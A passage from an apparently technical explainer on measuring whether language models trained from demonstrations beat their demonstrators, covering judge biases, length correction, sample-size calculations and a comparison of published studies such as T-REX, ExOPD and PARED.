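If judges are right 75% of the time, a model that truly beats its demonstrator in 60% of comparisons will appear to win only 55%. Mistakes that judges share with the demonstrator are a worse problem. For example, if support staff judging a chatbot misunderstand the same billing rule as the agent it learned from, they will mark the chatbot down for getting it right.

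A gold reward model can score thousands of answers cheaply and consistently. But it is also learned and has its own faults, and it is least trustworthy when it shares a base model or training data with the chatbot. Language models used as judges are almost as cheap and can follow written instructions about what to look for, but their biases can be as large as the effect the company wants to measure.

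### How much a model judge can distort the result

PARED shows how much the order of two answers can affect a judge's choice. When Wiliński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare answers from Qwen after SFT with answers from the original Qwen, its choice changed with the order in 17% of pairs. It changed in 63% of pairs for the original Gemma and a version trained with DPO, which were about equally good. A judge choosing at random would change its choice in only half the pairs, so on many pairs Gemini must have favoured an answer because of its position.

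Judging each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts keeps this bias from favouring either model, but it leaves less data. In the Gemma comparison, only 293 of 800 pairs produced a verdict.

Longer responses can also inflate a win rate, and they probably accounted for most of the largest gain that Zheng and colleagues found from extrapolating weights. But judges don't always choose the longer answer. In the PARED experiments, Gemini strongly preferred the model trained with the refitted reward, even though the model trained with the frozen reward wrote responses more than twice as long. Other flaws in the long responses outweighed any bias Gemini had toward length.

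One way to control for length is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as an input, and predict the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose the chatbot beats the agent in 60% of all pairs but writes 100 tokens more on average, and the regression predicts 52% at equal length. Most of the chatbot's lead is then associated with its longer answers. The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful extra steps, so it removes some of the credit for both. It also doesn't correct for other habits, such as using headings and bullet points. It is unreliable when the two sources' lengths hardly overlap, because few pairs then have answers of similar length.

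A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 0.2 points raises a 50% win rate to 55%. If GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judges the comparisons, this bias lowers the trained chatbot's win rate against the demonstrations. But it raises the trained chatbot's win rate against an untrained one, because training made the chatbot sound more like GPT-4.

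Wiliński and colleagues used different models as demonstrator, policy, scorer and judge to reduce this problem, though they don't estimate its size. The separation is also incomplete, because Gemma produced the helpfulness and harmlessness scores in PARED's reward and Gemini gave the verdicts. Google makes both models, so they may share some biases. The company could estimate the bias by having judges from two or three developers assess the same pairs and comparing the resulting win rates.

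### A test the company could run

1. **Set aside questions.** The company reserves questions that it won't use for SFT, for fitting the reward or for choosing settings. Wiliński and colleagues broke this rule in one set of runs with 500 demonstrations, where they chose checkpoints using the same judgements they reported. They warn that those win rates may be optimistic.
2. **Use the agent's own answers as the opponent.** The agent answers the reserved questions, with the same information that the chatbot gets. If the agent declines a question, the company counts it separately, since otherwise a refusal could look like a bad answer or drop out of the average.
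3. **Choose an unrelated judge.** The judge should come from a different developer than the demonstrator, the chatbot and any model that contributed to the reward. It reads each pair in both orders. Support staff judge a few hundred of the same pairs blind, to check that they agree with it.
4. **Match the lengths.** The company asks for answers of similar length, without cutting them off mid-sentence, and reports the win rate with and without a length correction.
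5. **Test several strengths of optimisation.** It could compare $N$ = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, or five values of $\lambda$. A single setting can't show whether quality is still rising or has already peaked. The company picks the best setting on half the questions and measures its win rate on the other half. If it tested five settings of a chatbot that was really no better than the agent, and the results were independent, there would be a 12% chance that at least one looked significantly better.
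6. **Add an ordinary baseline.** The company also samples $N$ answers from the SFT policy and selects one with a reward model trained on human comparisons. This shows whether the demonstration-derived reward does anything that an existing reward model couldn't.

The baseline matters because choosing among many answers helps with almost any decent reward. On Helpful, Sun and van der Schaar report a 93.2% win rate over the SFT policy for their Init-SFT reward, but the human-trained reward won 94.3% against the same policy, so the high win rate alone is not strong evidence for the Init-SFT reward. On Harmless, the figures were 67.7% and 48.6%, so there the demonstration-derived reward did improve on the human-trained one.

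The company should also ask the judges to score each answer, because a chatbot can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose the agent's answers always score 7 out of 10, while the chatbot's score 8 on 60% of questions and 2 on the rest. The chatbot wins 60% of comparisons, but its average score is 5.6, below the agent's 7.

### How many comparisons are enough?

To tell a 55% win rate from 50%, the company needs enough comparisons that chance would rarely produce such a gap. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a true 55%, the number is

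$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.5}\right)^2\approx 780$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3,140 | 4,200 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 |

With about 385 comparisons, an observed win rate of 55% would just reach statistical significance, but a chatbot whose true win rate is 55% would score below that about half the time. If judges pick the better response 75% of the time, a true win rate of 55% appears as 52.5%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect the chatbot's advantage reliably rises from 780 to more than 3,100.

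These figures count only comparisons that produce a winner. If a third of pairs end in contradictory verdicts, the company needs nearly 1,200 pairs to get 780 with a winner. Each pair should also use a different question. If the verdicts on ten answers to one question have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons. PARED's 800 comparisons per model came from 400 prompts, each answered once for adults and once for children, so its confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

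### What the published studies tested

The table applies the most important parts of the test to seven methods. The last column gives the sense of "surpass" that each study's evidence supports.

| Study | Demonstrator | Opponent | Measure | Surpassing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, T-REX | Partly trained game players and robot controllers; novice human players | The demonstrations | True game score or distance | Best demonstration, in 7 of 8 Atari games and 3 of 5 with human players |
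| Brown and colleagues, D-REX | Partly trained game players and robot controllers | The demonstrations | True score | Best demonstration, in 8 of 9 tasks |
| Shaikh and colleagues, DITTO | Authors of emails, posts and articles | Other training and prompting methods | GPT-4, or the people who wrote the examples | None |
| Sun and van der Schaar, Inverse-RLignment | GPT-4 | The demonstrations, by score only; SFT and an ordinary reward in judged pairs | Gold reward model; GPT-4 | Average demonstration, by gold score only |
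| Yang and colleagues, ExOPD | Copies of the student trained further; a larger model | The teacher | Checked mathematics and code | Teacher's average accuracy, by 1 to 2 points, for same-size teachers only |
| Cai and colleagues, RARO | Correct solutions; published poems | Other training methods; the expert's poems | Checked answers; GPT-5 | None |
| Wiliński and colleagues, PARED | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | The starting model; SFT in a few cases | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None |

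T-REX and D-REX have the strongest evidence of surpassing their demonstrators, though choosing the best of three training runs inflates both methods' results. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Some of D-REX's margins are also narrow. In Space Invaders, its lead over the best demonstration is only about 1.7 standard errors over 20 games, because scores varied so much between games (a standard deviation of 501 points).

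ExOPD passes more of the test than any other language-model study in the table. It compares the student with its teacher, uses a program to check the answers, and reports results at several values of $\lambda$, which show a peak. With one teacher, the student beat it on all four mathematics competitions, by 4.7 points on one and by 0.4 to 1.5 on the others. The average lead was 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem, so if each competition has 30 problems, the sampling error in that lead is at most about 1.1 points. The lead is probably real for these problems, but 120 problems are a small sample for predicting performance on new ones.

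DITTO's 68.8% win rate in the user study does not show that it surpassed its demonstrators, because the study did not include the participants' own emails in the comparison. It compared five methods only with one another, so their win rates, which range from 68.8% for DITTO down to 27.3% for an unassisted prompt, necessarily average 50%.

PARED mainly compares its trained models with the original Qwen, before training, which is much easier to beat than GPT-5.1. The prompts may have made it easier still, because they identified the audience only as "Population: A" or "Population: B". The model learned in training that B meant children, and the judge was instructed to prefer safer, more conservative answers for them. If the original Qwen received the same prompts, nothing in them indicated that B meant children. That would be consistent with SFT alone winning 85.8% of comparisons for children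 but 71.9% for adults.

The appendix to the PARED paper compares PARED directly with SFT for Gemma, and PARED won 65.9% to 34.1%. It does not compare PARED directly with the demonstrations. Win rates against a shared opponent are only a rough substitute for direct comparisons. Against the original Gemma, PARED won 61.8% of the time and SFT 50.1%, from which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that PARED would beat SFT 62% of the time, less than the actual 65.9%. Even this estimate is impossible for GPT-5.1, because Wiliński and colleagues report no win rate for its responses against the original model. They already had GPT-5.1's responses to the test prompts, so a direct test would have required only more judging.

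In games, mathematics and code, several models have beaten their demonstrators on measures that don't depend on taste. In open-ended writing, the only positive result in the table is Sun and van der Schaar's, which relies on gold reward models and short answers. When a judge compared a model's writing directly with the expert's, the model clearly lost, as RARO did against published poems.

The difficulty of judging writing is one part of the explanation, and the strength of the demonstrators is another. The demonstrators that were surpassed were novices, partly trained programs, or teachers the same size as their students, and all had room to improve. In the writing studies, by contrast, small models learned from GPT-4, GPT-5.1 or published poets. A fairer test of reward extrapolation in writing would use a demonstrator about as capable as the model, such as an ordinary support agent whose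 answers are good but often curt.
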